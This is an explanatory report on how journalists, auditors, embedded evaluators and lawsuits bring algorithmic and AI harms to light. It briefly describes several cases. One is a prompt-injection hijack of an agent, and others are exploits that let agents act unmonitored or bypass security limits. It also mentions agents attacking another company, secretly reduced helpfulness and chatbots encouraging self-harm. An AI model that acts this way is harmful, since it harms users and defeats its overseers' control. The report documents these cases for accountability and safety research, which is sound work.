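Journalists used deception to test companies long before chatbots existed. In 1992 two ABC journalists used false work histories to get jobs at Food Lion, an American supermarket chain, and filmed with hidden cameras what appeared to be staff selling old meat and fish. Food Lion said the broadcast was misleading, but it sued over how the journalists had got the footage rather than for libel. In 1997 a jury awarded more than $5.5 million in punitive damages, which the trial judge cut to $315,000. In 1999 an appeals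 court threw out the finding of fraud, leaving Food Lion with $1 for trespass and $1 for the journalists' disloyalty as employees. The court also ruled that the company couldn't recover its losses from the broadcast without meeting the standard for libel.

An undercover employee can learn things that a chatbot tester can't, such as what managers tell staff to do with old fish, so undercover reporting is better at explaining why harms happen. Its proof is weaker in one respect, because a hidden camera records a few shifts in a few stores and nobody can repeat them.

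Reporters who test chatbots don't trespass or take a wage from the company, so much of the Food Lion judgment doesn't apply to them. Their main legal risk is breaking the contract they accept when they open an account. Terms of service commonly forbid false ages, attempts to get round safeguards, or both, and OpenAI's complaint against the Times shows that a company is willing to allege a breach. A company can usually recover compensation only for losses it can prove, and one fake account causes almost no loss.

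Testing a chatbot through a fake account looks unlikely to bring criminal liability in the United States. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), a federal judge held that researchers who wanted to open fake accounts on job sites, to test them for discrimination, would not break the federal computer fraud law just by violating the sites' terms. Other courts don't have to follow that ruling. The content a tester requests carries more legal risk than the account. Reuters did not ask Grok for full nudity or explicit sex acts, which could fall under US laws against abusive images. Testers who stay within such limits won't learn how a system handles the worst requests.

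A company can also cut off a tester's access or sue over the story. In 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying its political advertising. In November 2023 X sued Media Matters, a campaign group that had reported finding big companies' advertisements next to pro-Nazi posts. X's complaint resembled the objection that testers use contrived prompts. It said the group had set up an account to follow only extremists and large advertisers, then refreshed the page until the two appeared together. Media Matters laid off staff the following year and blamed the cost of its legal battles. A small newsroom would have reason to consider that cost before testing Grok, which now belongs to the same business as X.

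## What can independent audits show that single cases cannot?

A reporter who asks a chatbot the same question 50 times can estimate how often it gives a dangerous answer. In an audit, people independent of a system's maker run a planned test on many cases and count the results. The Volkswagen road tests were an audit in this sense, and three cars were enough because the law set a limit that every car had to meet. No such limit exists for a credit score or a prediction that someone will commit a crime, so auditors compare the system's results for different groups of people.

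### Counting mistakes in two groups

Auditors testing a program that predicts which tenants will fall behind on their rent first need a sample. They look for a landlord who bought the predictions but ignored them, because if a landlord turned away everyone the program flagged, nobody would know whether those people would have paid. They take 1,000 tenants from each of two groups. Then they choose an outcome, such as owing two months' rent at any point in the first year, and compare the predictions with what the tenants did. The numbers here are invented.

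| | Group A | Group B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tenants who fell behind | 500 | 200 |
| – of these, flagged by the program | 350 | 140 |
| Tenants who paid on time | 500 | 800 |
| – of these, flagged by the program | 150 | 60 |
| False positive rate (flagged, among those who paid) | 30% | 7.5% |
| False negative rate (missed, among those who fell behind) | 30% | 30% |
| Share of flagged tenants who fell behind | 70% | 70% |

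A reliable tenant in group A is four times as likely to be wrongly flagged as one in group B. The program's maker can correctly reply that a flag means the same thing in both groups, since 70% of flagged tenants in each fell behind on rent.

The outcome data needs as much scrutiny as the program. If the landlord gave tenants in group B an extra month before recording a debt, the table would make group A look less reliable than it is.

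### COMPAS, and why both sides had their sums right

COMPAS is a controversial program that scores how likely a defendant is to reoffend, from 1 to 10. For *Machine Bias* (2016), Angwin, Larson and colleagues at ProPublica used a public records request to get the scores of people arrested in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014. They searched court records for new charges over the next two years. They treated a score of 5 or more as a prediction that the person would reoffend, and had usable data on more than 7,000 people.

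| | Black defendants | White defendants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reoffended within two years | 51.4% | 39.4% |
| False positive rate | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| False negative rate | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Share of higher-risk defendants who reoffended | 63.0% | 59.1% |

ProPublica emphasised the two middle rows, while Northpointe, the company that sold COMPAS, emphasised the last one. In *COMPAS Risk Scales* (2016), Northpointe's researchers Dieterich, Mendoza and Brennan argued that a judge looking at a high score wants to know how often people with that score reoffend, and that this rate hardly depended on race.

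Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact*, showed why the two sides could not both get what they wanted. Let *p* be the share of a group that reoffends, PPV the share of flagged people who do, and FNR the false negative rate. In a group of *N* people, the program correctly flags *N* × *p* × (1 − FNR). For every correct flag there are (1 − PPV) ÷ PPV wrong ones. Dividing the wrong flags by the *N* × (1 − *p*) people who don't reoffend gives the false positive rate:

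FPR = *p* ÷ (1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV) ÷ PPV × (1 − FNR)

If *p* differs between two groups, then PPV, FNR and FPR cannot all be equal, apart from trivial cases such as a program that never flags anyone wrongly. PPV and FNR are the same for both groups of invented tenants, so their FPRs have to differ. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a similar result for risk scores.

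No further audit could have settled which measure of fairness the courts should use. A defendant who would never reoffend has good reason to care about ProPublica's measure, since he may lose his liberty because of a wrong score. Both sides also relied on charges because they could not observe crime itself. If police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, the recorded reoffending rate, *p*, is too high for Black defendants.

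ProPublica published its data and code, so outsiders could correct its analysis in a way they could not have corrected a screenshot. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that the reporters had applied their two-year cutoff to people who did not reoffend but not to people who did. The mistake inflated the overall reoffending rate from about 36% to 45%, but it barely changed the false positive and false negative rates, so the main finding held.

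The consequences were modest. Two months after the article, Wisconsin's Supreme Court let judges keep using COMPAS in sentencing but required that they receive a written warning about its limits, including doubts about how it classified minority offenders.

### Naming the companies

Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) had to build their own sample for *Gender Shades* because the usual collections of test photographs showed mostly lighter-skinned people. They gathered portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries, labelled each by sex and skin type, and submitted them to three commercial programs that guess a person's sex from a face. Each program misclassified at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men, but between 21% and 35% of darker-skinned women. This gap was not visible in the programs' overall accuracy, which was between 88% and 94%.

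In August 2018 Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test and added two companies. *Actionable Auditing* (2019) compares the results for these two with those for the companies in the first audit.

| Company | Named in the first audit | Errors on darker-skinned women, 2017 | Errors on darker-skinned women, 2018 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
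| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% |

This is unusually good evidence that an audit changed something, though it covers only five companies. Nobody measured Amazon and Kairos in 2017, so they may have improved too. The three named companies may also have improved more on well-lit official portraits, which the audit used, than on faces in general. Still, all three released improved versions within months, after selling the faulty ones without any apparent hurry to fix them.

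Neither audit could show why the programs failed. Buolamwini and Gebru suspected unrepresentative training photographs, but they had no access to the companies' data.

### A program that predicted the wrong thing

*Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines a commercial program that hospitals used to pick patients for extra nursing help. A large academic hospital gave the researchers the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients, the data behind the scores, and the patients' later medical records. The researchers also knew what the program's makers had designed it to predict.

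At the score where the hospital automatically considered patients for help, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients had 3.8. The researchers traced this gap to the program predicting how much patients would cost instead of how ill they would be. Black patients cost roughly $1,800 a year less than equally ill white patients, partly because they had worse access to care. The program predicted costs about equally well for both races, so an auditor who checked only whether it worked as intended would have missed the problem.

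The company repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients across the country and found the same bias. Working with the researchers, it tried a version that also predicted illness, and the number of excess chronic conditions among Black patients fell by 84%. Removing the bias at the original hospital would have raised the share of Black patients among those selected for help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

Of the three audits, this one comes closest to passing all four tests. It explained the failure without leaked emails because the cause was a design decision that showed up in the data. It could not show whether anyone at the company had foreseen the problem.

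### Auditing assistants that answer in prose

Auditing a chatbot is harder, because someone has to judge every answer. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, journalists at 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries put questions about the news to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity and scored more than 3,000 answers. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers, and in 76% of Gemini's. The broadcasters lifted technical blocks on their sites during the test, so the assistants had better access to their journalism than usual.

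Broadcasters compete with chatbots for readers, so their scoring of the answers deserves a close look. But the study gives an error rate, which single cases cannot.

Other tests look for one serious hole. In July 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, attacked ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that operates a computer for its user. It found two security faults that at first looked useless to an attacker, but combining them with a trick that hijacks the agent's instructions produced an attack that worked about half the time. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), a successful attacker could have controlled the computers the agent was using and impersonated the user on websites where they had logged in. Most researchers can't count on the early access and cooperation that OpenAI gave CAISI.

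### What gets in an outsider's way

Researchers who test safeguards risk losing their accounts and being sued, as reporters do. Midjourney, which sells an image generator, repeatedly banned the artist Reid Southen while he was showing that the generator could reproduce frames from well-known films.

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) reviewed the policies of seven AI companies and proposed two promises. In a legal safe harbour, a company would agree not to sue over good-faith research that followed its rules on reporting faults. In a technical one, it would agree not to suspend accounts for such research. The second promise is harder to keep because a researcher asking for instructions to make a weapon looks to the company just like a criminal doing so. The paper suggested letting universities or other independent bodies vet researchers in advance, or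 at least giving suspended users a proper appeal. More than 350 people signed an open letter supporting the idea.

A company's promise not to sue researchers doesn't bind a prosecutor or a film studio. But the law is probably not the main obstacle to independent audits. In October 2024 the US Copyright Office refused to recommend exempting AI safety researchers from the rule against breaking digital locks. It found that the problems the researchers described came mostly from the platforms' own control over access, which an exemption would not have changed.

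Companies exercise that control in other ways too. When Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude in August 2025 for breaking its terms, it kept an exception for safety evaluations, according to Cybernews' *Anthropic cuts off OpenAI's access to Claude over rule breach*. That summer, each company also ran its own safety tests on the other's released models and published the results, according to OpenAI. Such tests can be useful for finding faults, but rivals aren't independent auditors.

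An auditor can also measure the wrong thing without knowing it. In June 2026 users noticed a hidden limit described in the system card, the document in which a developer reports its tests and known faults, for Anthropic's newest Claude models. Anthropic would detect requests that seemed aimed at building advanced language models and make Claude less helpful with them, without telling the user. The programmer Willison (2026) recorded on his blog that Anthropic apologised and agreed to make the limit visible. A researcher who had tested Claude on such work before that change might have reported that the model was weak, unaware that Anthropic had deliberately limited it.

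Researchers who find a fault often have nowhere obvious to report it. Wei and Heim distinguish incidents, which the public databases catalogue, from flaws, which are conditions that could lead to incidents. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre and colleagues, 2025) makes three proposals for reporting flaws. The first is a standard report form, so that a company could reproduce the fault and see whom it might affect. The second is for developers to run disclosure programmes with legal protection, as software companies do for security bugs. The third is a centre that would pass reports on to every company concerned, since a trick that defeats one company's safeguards often works on others.

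In 2023 a team led by Milad Nasr found that asking ChatGPT to repeat one word forever could make it output text from its training data, including people's contact details. The team extracted more than 10,000 passages with about $200 of queries. It told OpenAI at the end of August and waited 90 days before publishing, a convention borrowed from computer security.

### When the law orders an audit

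New York City tried to make audits of hiring tools routine. Since July 2023 it has enforced Local Law 144, which forbids employers to use certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has checked them for bias within the past year. Employers must publish a summary of the audit and tell applicants about the tool.

The auditor calculates an impact ratio. If a tool selects 30% of women and 40% of men, the ratio for women is 0.75. The calculation doesn't use any information about how well anyone would have done the job, so it is easy to do but cannot reveal false positives or false negatives. The law doesn't set a minimum ratio.

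For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The other employers weren't necessarily breaking the law, because it covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. An employer with a poor ratio has a reason to decide that its tool falls outside the law, since rejected applicants could use the published figures in a lawsuit.

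New York City mostly relied on complaints to enforce Local Law 144 and received two in the first two years, according to the New York State Comptroller's *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025). The city's enforcement agency also checked 32 companies itself and found one possible breach. The comptroller's auditors looked at the same companies and found at least 17.

Employers choose and pay these auditors, just as companies choose and pay their accountants, who seldom exposed the large frauds in Dyck and colleagues' study. But New York's results suggest a more basic weakness than auditors favouring their clients, since most employers never published an audit that anyone could criticise.

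### Evaluators with a desk in the building

Outsiders can audit an unreleased model only if its developer invites them. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, began reviewing Anthropic's risk reports in October 2025. In March 2026, a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents and found several new weaknesses.

METR's public reviews have to persuade readers who can't see the evidence, so they comment on the redactions. METR (2025) judged that, on balance, Anthropic's stated reasons justified the redactions in the first report. METR (2026) read the unredacted version of a later report and assessed the redactions against four criteria, including their scope and the reasons given for them. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) disclosed that METR had seen five passages missing from the public version.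 Readers still don't know what those passages contain, but they know that someone outside the company has read them.

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a wider exercise in February and March 2026. The companies could approve which non-public evidence METR disclosed, but METR kept editorial control. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, except where noted, the companies held back nothing else that mattered to its conclusions.

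OpenAI's pilot that summer was less open. From July 21 to August 11, one researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research, another nonprofit, tested the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents. They had access to code, documents and some technical staff. They were escorted on site and used company devices that never left the premises. They found an exploit that could have let agents take hundreds of actions unmonitored, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. They also found a possible way for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to bypass its security limits and act with its user's full permissions.

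OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public received a broad summary in October. OpenAI had the right to redact the summary, and the agreement barred the researchers from independently disclosing the redactions. OpenAI told the researchers that it had patched the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. The pilot did very well on detection, because it found faults that no user could have found. Outsiders have to rely on the word of three organisations for proof of those faults and for the claim that anything changed.

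In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings without the company editing them, and OpenAI agreed within days. But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* quoted two people who said that both companies were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish as late as October 5. Anthropic said this did not describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports.

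Anthropic's agreement with METR, announced on October 15, goes much further than OpenAI's pilot. Six METR staff have company computers, office space and roughly the same internal access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about its risks, incidents or practices. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance, and that METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was cut. Other evaluators get weaker terms. For example, SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit reviewing one chapter of a risk report, needs Anthropic's approval to publish, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

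METR's team is not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged material or the models' internal design, known as their architecture. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic fears leaks because evaluators may also work for its competitors, though the company says it will try to share architectural details when the stakes justify it. The commercial concern is understandable, but the architecture may also be the source of an important risk. Current models write out much of their reasoning, and investigators read it to work out why an agent misbehaved. Some researchers worry that new designs will let models reason without leaving that record. METR could probably notice that the written reasoning had become less useful, but might not be able to explain why without seeing the architecture.

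OpenAI announced its own programme on November 16 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access" in September. A critic of the programme told Boise State Public Radio that none of the four can read the company's internal Slack messages and that some can speak only to staff OpenAI has approved (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to others and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, reported that the company may also withhold material from Apollo on grounds of security, intellectual property or technical infeasibility (*OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all*, 2026).

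The work is also narrow in scope. Transluce has six weeks to study the tests OpenAI runs on its models after training, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Apollo has six people for four months to look for signs that models try to undermine the controls on them. Apollo also secured the right to explain the limits of its work in public, which Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats as essential. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomed the choice of assessors but pointed out that none will check whether OpenAI keeps its safety commitments.

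Apollo's most restrictive term covers what OpenAI employees tell its team. Apollo can publish such information only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo may report that OpenAI declined to confirm something. This protects OpenAI from rumour, but it also weakens the kind of source that mattered most at Theranos, where employees told a reporter what the company would never have confirmed. Staff may be reluctant to talk in any case. That autumn, OpenAI fired three safety researchers after investigating their contacts with an outsider. It said they had mishandled sensitive information, which they dispute. One of them said former colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties, according to The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*.

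Evaluators may also censor themselves. METR and Redwood investigated after OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July. They acknowledged that the risk of deterring developers from inviting outside investigators had influenced how they wrote and redacted their report, though they stood by its findings. No contract can remove this pressure while developers decide which evaluators to invite back.

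Anthropic compares its evaluators to the government examiners who work inside large banks. But a bank can't choose its examiners or refuse to show them its books. Bank examiners are less free to disclose what they find, since US law keeps most of it confidential. The White House accord that AI executives signed in late September lists independent evaluation among its four safety measures but, as Reuters notes, does not say how the reviews should work.

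## What have lawsuits brought out?

An outside evaluator sees what a developer has agreed to show, but in a lawsuit a judge can order a company to hand over its records. Reaching that stage usually takes years, and much of what the company hands over stays with the lawyers and the judge.

### What becomes public, and when

The main AI cases are American civil suits, in which a plaintiff asks for money or for a change in a company's conduct.

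| Stage | What happens | What the public can learn |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Complaint | The plaintiff sets out the claims | The allegations, usually in full |
| Motion to dismiss | The defendant argues that the claims fail even if every alleged fact is true | The judge's view of the law, but no findings of fact |
| Discovery | Each side demands documents and questions the other's witnesses under oath | Little, unless a lawyer files the material in court |
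| Summary judgment | The judge decides whether the evidence leaves anything to try | The evidence that lawyers cite, minus what the judge seals |
| Trial | A jury or judge hears the evidence and decides | Most of the evidence, and a verdict |
| Settlement | The two sides agree to stop, at any stage | Often only that the case is over |

During discovery, the judge usually signs a protective order, which limits who may read documents that a company marks as confidential. Companies hand over more documents, with less fighting, when only the other side's lawyers will read them. But those lawyers may learn what a company knew and be barred for years from telling anyone.

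Newspapers quote complaints from the day plaintiffs file them, so the public often reads the allegations long before seeing any evidence. Lawyers use the phrase "on information and belief" for claims they think are true but can't yet support.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024. According to ABA Journal's *Generative artificial intelligence developers face lawsuits over user suicides*, his mother, Megan Garcia, discovered only afterwards that he had been in a relationship with a chatbot on Character.AI, an app whose users talk to invented characters. That October she sued the company behind the app, its two founders and Google, which had hired the founders and licensed the company's technology.

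Megan Garcia's complaint, *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2024), included screenshots and the full transcript of one conversation. She alleged that chatbots had drawn her son into sexual conversations, and that one kept bringing up suicide after he had mentioned it. Her record was incomplete. Users could edit a chatbot's replies, and where the word "edited" appeared she couldn't tell what the original had been. She learned about his last exchange from a police report. Her lawyers argued that the company should have the originals.

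She had much less evidence about what the company knew. The complaint relied on press reports, including one that Google had turned down the founders' earlier chatbot over safety and fairness, and on guesses about what later evidence would show. For example, her lawyers alleged on information and belief that the company had misrepresented the app's safety to get an age rating of 12 and over, and wrote that they expected discovery to show similar misrepresentations to other retailers and in its marketing.

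Discovery produced more messages. Megan Garcia told a Senate subcommittee that her lawyers had read what her son wrote in the minutes before his death, but that she could not, because the company claimed the messages were trade secrets (*Testimony of Megan Garcia*, 2025).

The company argued that the constitutional right to free speech protected what its chatbots produced. Google said it was a separate company and had not designed or managed the app. On May 21, 2025, Judge Anne Conway denied the company's request to dismiss the main claims on free-speech grounds, according to Akin's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025). She was "not prepared" to treat the output as speech "at this stage", as the Free Speech Center reported, and she let the claims against Google go ahead. A judge at that stage assumes the allegations are true, so she made no finding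 about what caused the boy's death.

In January 2026, Google and Character.AI agreed to settle a Florida lawsuit linked to a teenager's suicide, along with four cases in New York, Colorado and Texas, according to ABC 17 News. A court will therefore probably never rule on the claims. The Gleaner's *Google and chatbot maker Character to settle lawsuit* (2026) reports that none of the court papers gave the terms. The Florida court dismissed the case and allowed the two sides 90 days to complete the settlement or ask to reopen it, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026).

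### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI that August. They had his conversations with ChatGPT. According to Fortune (2025), his parents said in their complaint that he had mentioned suicide 213 times in those conversations and the chatbot had mentioned it 1,275 times, and that OpenAI's own systems had flagged 377 messages for self-harm.

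The last number is the most relevant to what the company knew, but a flag shows only that software had classified a message as a sign of danger. It doesn't show whether any employee read the message or what OpenAI's rules required next. The company's internal records could show both.

OpenAI replied in November that ChatGPT had told the teenager to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described suicidal thoughts going back several years before he used it, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). The Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* (2026) quotes a passage in which OpenAI also blamed his "misuse" of the product. The two sides' counts are compatible, since a chatbot can tell a user to seek help 100 times and still mention suicide more than 1,000 times.

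OpenAI said the complaint had used "selective portions" of the chats, and gave the court the transcripts under seal, so the public can't read them. The Decoder reported that the family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, accused the company of releasing the model, GPT-4o, despite concerns about flattery and safety. In December OpenAI (2025) said the family had chosen to keep only some of the transcripts sealed. The company had first asked for secrecy, saying the transcripts were sensitive, but the family wanted more of the record in public despite having the most reason to want privacy.

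Other families sued too. On February 3, 2026, a judge joined Raine and 11 more suits into one proceeding and paused them all until a new judge could take over, according to San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). Seven of the other plaintiffs had asked for the suits to be joined because they expected to search terabytes of OpenAI's data and saw no point in doing so separately. OpenAI supported the request, and Adam's father opposed it. Nobody could file a discovery motion during the pause, but the two sides still had to discuss existing disputes.

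By late July there were about two dozen chatbot harm cases, and lawyers told the new judge to expect 50 or more, according to *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (Swift, 2026). The judge was still deciding how to run litigation that could last years. In one week of October, eight states and five sets of private plaintiffs filed new suits, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026).

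### The words are there, but did they cause the harm?

A transcript in a lawsuit is better evidence than a screenshot on Reddit, because the company has its own copy and a reason to expose a forgery, and lawyers who submit a forgery risk punishment. In the Raine case, OpenAI's objections are about context and cause, and nobody seems to be arguing that the messages are fake.

Cause is much harder. In an American civil case, the plaintiff has to show that the product more likely than not contributed to the harm. Suppose that a psychiatric illness strikes 30 in every 100,000 heavy chatbot users in a year, and 20 in every 100,000 similar people who don't use chatbots. These numbers are invented. If the chatbots account for the whole difference, they caused 10 of the 30 cases, so the chance that a chatbot caused any one of them is:

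(30 − 20) ÷ 30 = 33%

With statistics alone, all 30 patients would lose, including the 10 whom the chatbots harmed. The rate among users would have to be above 40, more than double the ordinary rate, before the chance that a chatbot had harmed a given patient passed 50%. Lawyers can add evidence about the individual, and a transcript is unusually good evidence of that kind, but a defendant will point to other problems in the person's life. A therapist who didn't know about the app had diagnosed Setzer with anxiety and a mood disorder. His mother's lawyers said the app caused his problems, but a defence lawyer could have said he used it so much because he was already unhappy.

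Nobody has measured rates of harm among chatbot users. In the PFOA litigation, a panel of epidemiologists determined for the whole class which diseases were probably linked to exposure. A similar study of chatbots would need records of who used them and how, which the developers hold.

Some cases have a clearer chain of events. Wan Bowen, a 31-year-old software engineer in Seattle with severe epilepsy, died in February 2026 after coming off her anti-seizure medicine. Her parents sued OpenAI on October 27, alleging that ChatGPT had written her a schedule for stopping it. The New York Times reviewed her chat history and found that she had expressed concern about the process at least 158 times, according to City News Service's *Parents Sue OpenAI After Daughter Dies During ChatGPT-Advised Drug Taper* (2026). The medical examiner attributed her death to epilepsy, and a blood test found far too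 little of the drug. OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and said that she had used an older model it no longer offers. No court has ruled on the case, and OpenAI could argue that she would have cut the dose anyway because she worried that the drug was affecting her speech before job interviews.

### When the plaintiff has no transcript

The people who sued UnitedHealth, the largest American health insurer, had only its refusals to pay for care as evidence. Its subsidiary naviHealth developed nH Predict, an algorithm that estimates how much care a patient will need after leaving hospital. In November 2023 the families of two patients who had died alleged that UnitedHealth had used the algorithm to cut off care that doctors considered necessary.

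The complaint's most famous claim was that patients overturned more than 90% of the refusals they appealed. It also alleged that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. People with strong cases are presumably more likely to appeal, so we can't infer from the 90% figure how often refusals were wrong overall. A spokesperson for the subsidiary's parent company has said the tool does not make coverage decisions.

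The judge dismissed several state-law claims because federal Medicare law overrides them, but let the claims for breach of the insurance contract continue, according to Midpage's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc* (2025). UnitedHealth then asked to limit discovery at first to whether it had used the tool in place of doctors for the named plaintiffs. The plaintiffs would have had to win on that question before getting broader evidence. The court refused the request in September 2025, as Becker's reported in *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*.

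The plaintiffs still had to go back to court for the documents. On March 9, 2026, a magistrate judge granted all or part of their requests in six of seven categories, according to Becker's (*Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*). UnitedHealth had until April 29 to produce tens of thousands of documents covering nearly a decade (Hilton, 2026, *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial docs*). In May the court moved the deadlines for the rest of discovery and for the request to represent all affected patients as a class. The plaintiffs' brief in *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc* (2026) shows that in August the two sides were arguing over whether UnitedHealth could add a new defence more than a year after the deadline. Almost three years after the families sued, no court had decided whether the algorithm overrode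 doctors.

In February 2023, Derek Mobley sued Workday, which sells recruitment software to large employers, alleging discrimination by race, age and disability. Employers that used the software had rejected him more than 100 times. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. The timing suggests that a machine made the decision, but it doesn't show why he was rejected.

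Workday says that it does not reject applicants and that its customers do the hiring. In May 2025 Judge Rita Lin allowed Mobley to invite other applicants aged 40 and over to join his age claim. She said that Workday's position contradicted his allegations and that a low score might count as a recommendation not to hire, according to Mealey's *Judge Certifies Collective Action In Workday AI Hiring Suit*. Workday can challenge the grouping after discovery, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*.

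Workday tried to keep the case small by arguing that the group would be unmanageable, saying that its system had processed about 1.1 billion rejected applications in the period, according to Labor and Employment Law Insights. The figure measures how widely the software was used, not whether it was biased, since most applicants for any job get rejected. But it is an unusually concrete fact about a system that applicants can't see.

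In January 2026 the court criticised Mobley's lawyers, who appeared to have done little of the discovery they needed although a major motion was due in two days. According to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, by July Workday had failed to get claims under California law removed or to obtain an early appeal on whether the federal age law lets job applicants sue over unequal results. Appeals courts in other parts of the country have held that it doesn't, so that question may yet end the age claim. Nobody has yet proved in court that the software discriminates.

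If the case gives Mobley's experts access to the data, they could compare applicants of different ages who were otherwise alike, much as New York's investigators compared similar Apple Card customers. This would amount to a court-ordered audit, and its results could help Workday as easily as Mobley.

### A trial, for once

Elon Musk's suit against OpenAI concerned corporate conduct, not a faulty AI system. He had given OpenAI $38 million in its early years as a nonprofit, and in 2024 he accused its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, of manipulating him into giving the money and then pursuing profit. OpenAI denied the accusation. The case went to trial in Oakland in the spring of 2026.

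In Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, lawyers spent three weeks showing the jury emails, diary entries and private text messages, and the evidence covered the board's brief removal of Sam Altman in 2023 (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). On May 18 the jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. The verdict was advisory, but the judge adopted it and dismissed his claims (OPB, 2026, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*). She said there was a "substantial amount of evidence" for the finding. Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal (The Daily Record, 2026, *Elon Musk loses lawsuit against OpenAI*).

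The court never decided whether OpenAI's leaders had misled Musk. His suit failed completely, but it made public more of an AI developer's internal correspondence than the Garcia and Raine cases combined. Musk is one of the richest people in the world and owns a rival company, so he could afford to refuse a settlement, as few families could.

### Who holds which record

In the tobacco and PFOA cases, the decisive documents were the companies' own. Smokers had illnesses and a farmer had a dying herd, but they had nothing in writing that connected the harm to the defendant. In the chatbot cases, the user's phone often contains a word-for-word record of what the chatbot said, so plaintiffs can file detailed complaints from the start and are well placed to prove that a failure happened.

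The records of what a company knew are still in its own files, and discovery is the main way to get them without a leak. AI suits are moving through discovery at about the usual speed. Robert Bilott sued DuPont in 1999 and could describe its files to regulators in March 2001. Minnesota took less than four years to sue the cigarette makers, obtain their papers and settle. In the AI suit against UnitedHealth, the plaintiffs waited 28 months for their main order on documents. At a similar pace to these cases, the coordinated ChatGPT cases might produce their most important documents in 2028 or 2029, so it's too early to conclude that lawsuits are worse at explaining AI failures than they were at explaining corporate harms.

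AI products change much faster, however. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from the consumer version of ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, while the suits about it were on hold. A court can order a company to preserve an old model, but journalists and researchers can no longer question it as ordinary users did.

The chat transcript may also belong to someone other than the plaintiff. James Gates sued OpenAI in 2026, alleging that ChatGPT had helped his wife plan to poison him, according to the Hindustan Times. Prosecutors had dropped the criminal case against her for lack of evidence. Plaintiffs like him, who took no part in the chats, depend on the police, the user or the company for the record.

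Even if a company's records show that it knew of a danger, the law may not have required it to act. Relatives of victims of a mass shooting in Canada are suing OpenAI in California. In November 2026, OpenAI argued that it does not have a psychotherapist's duty to warn the authorities about a violent patient (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits*). If the court agrees, plaintiffs could prove that the company knew of a danger and still have no legal claim based on that knowledge.

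### The cases nobody hears

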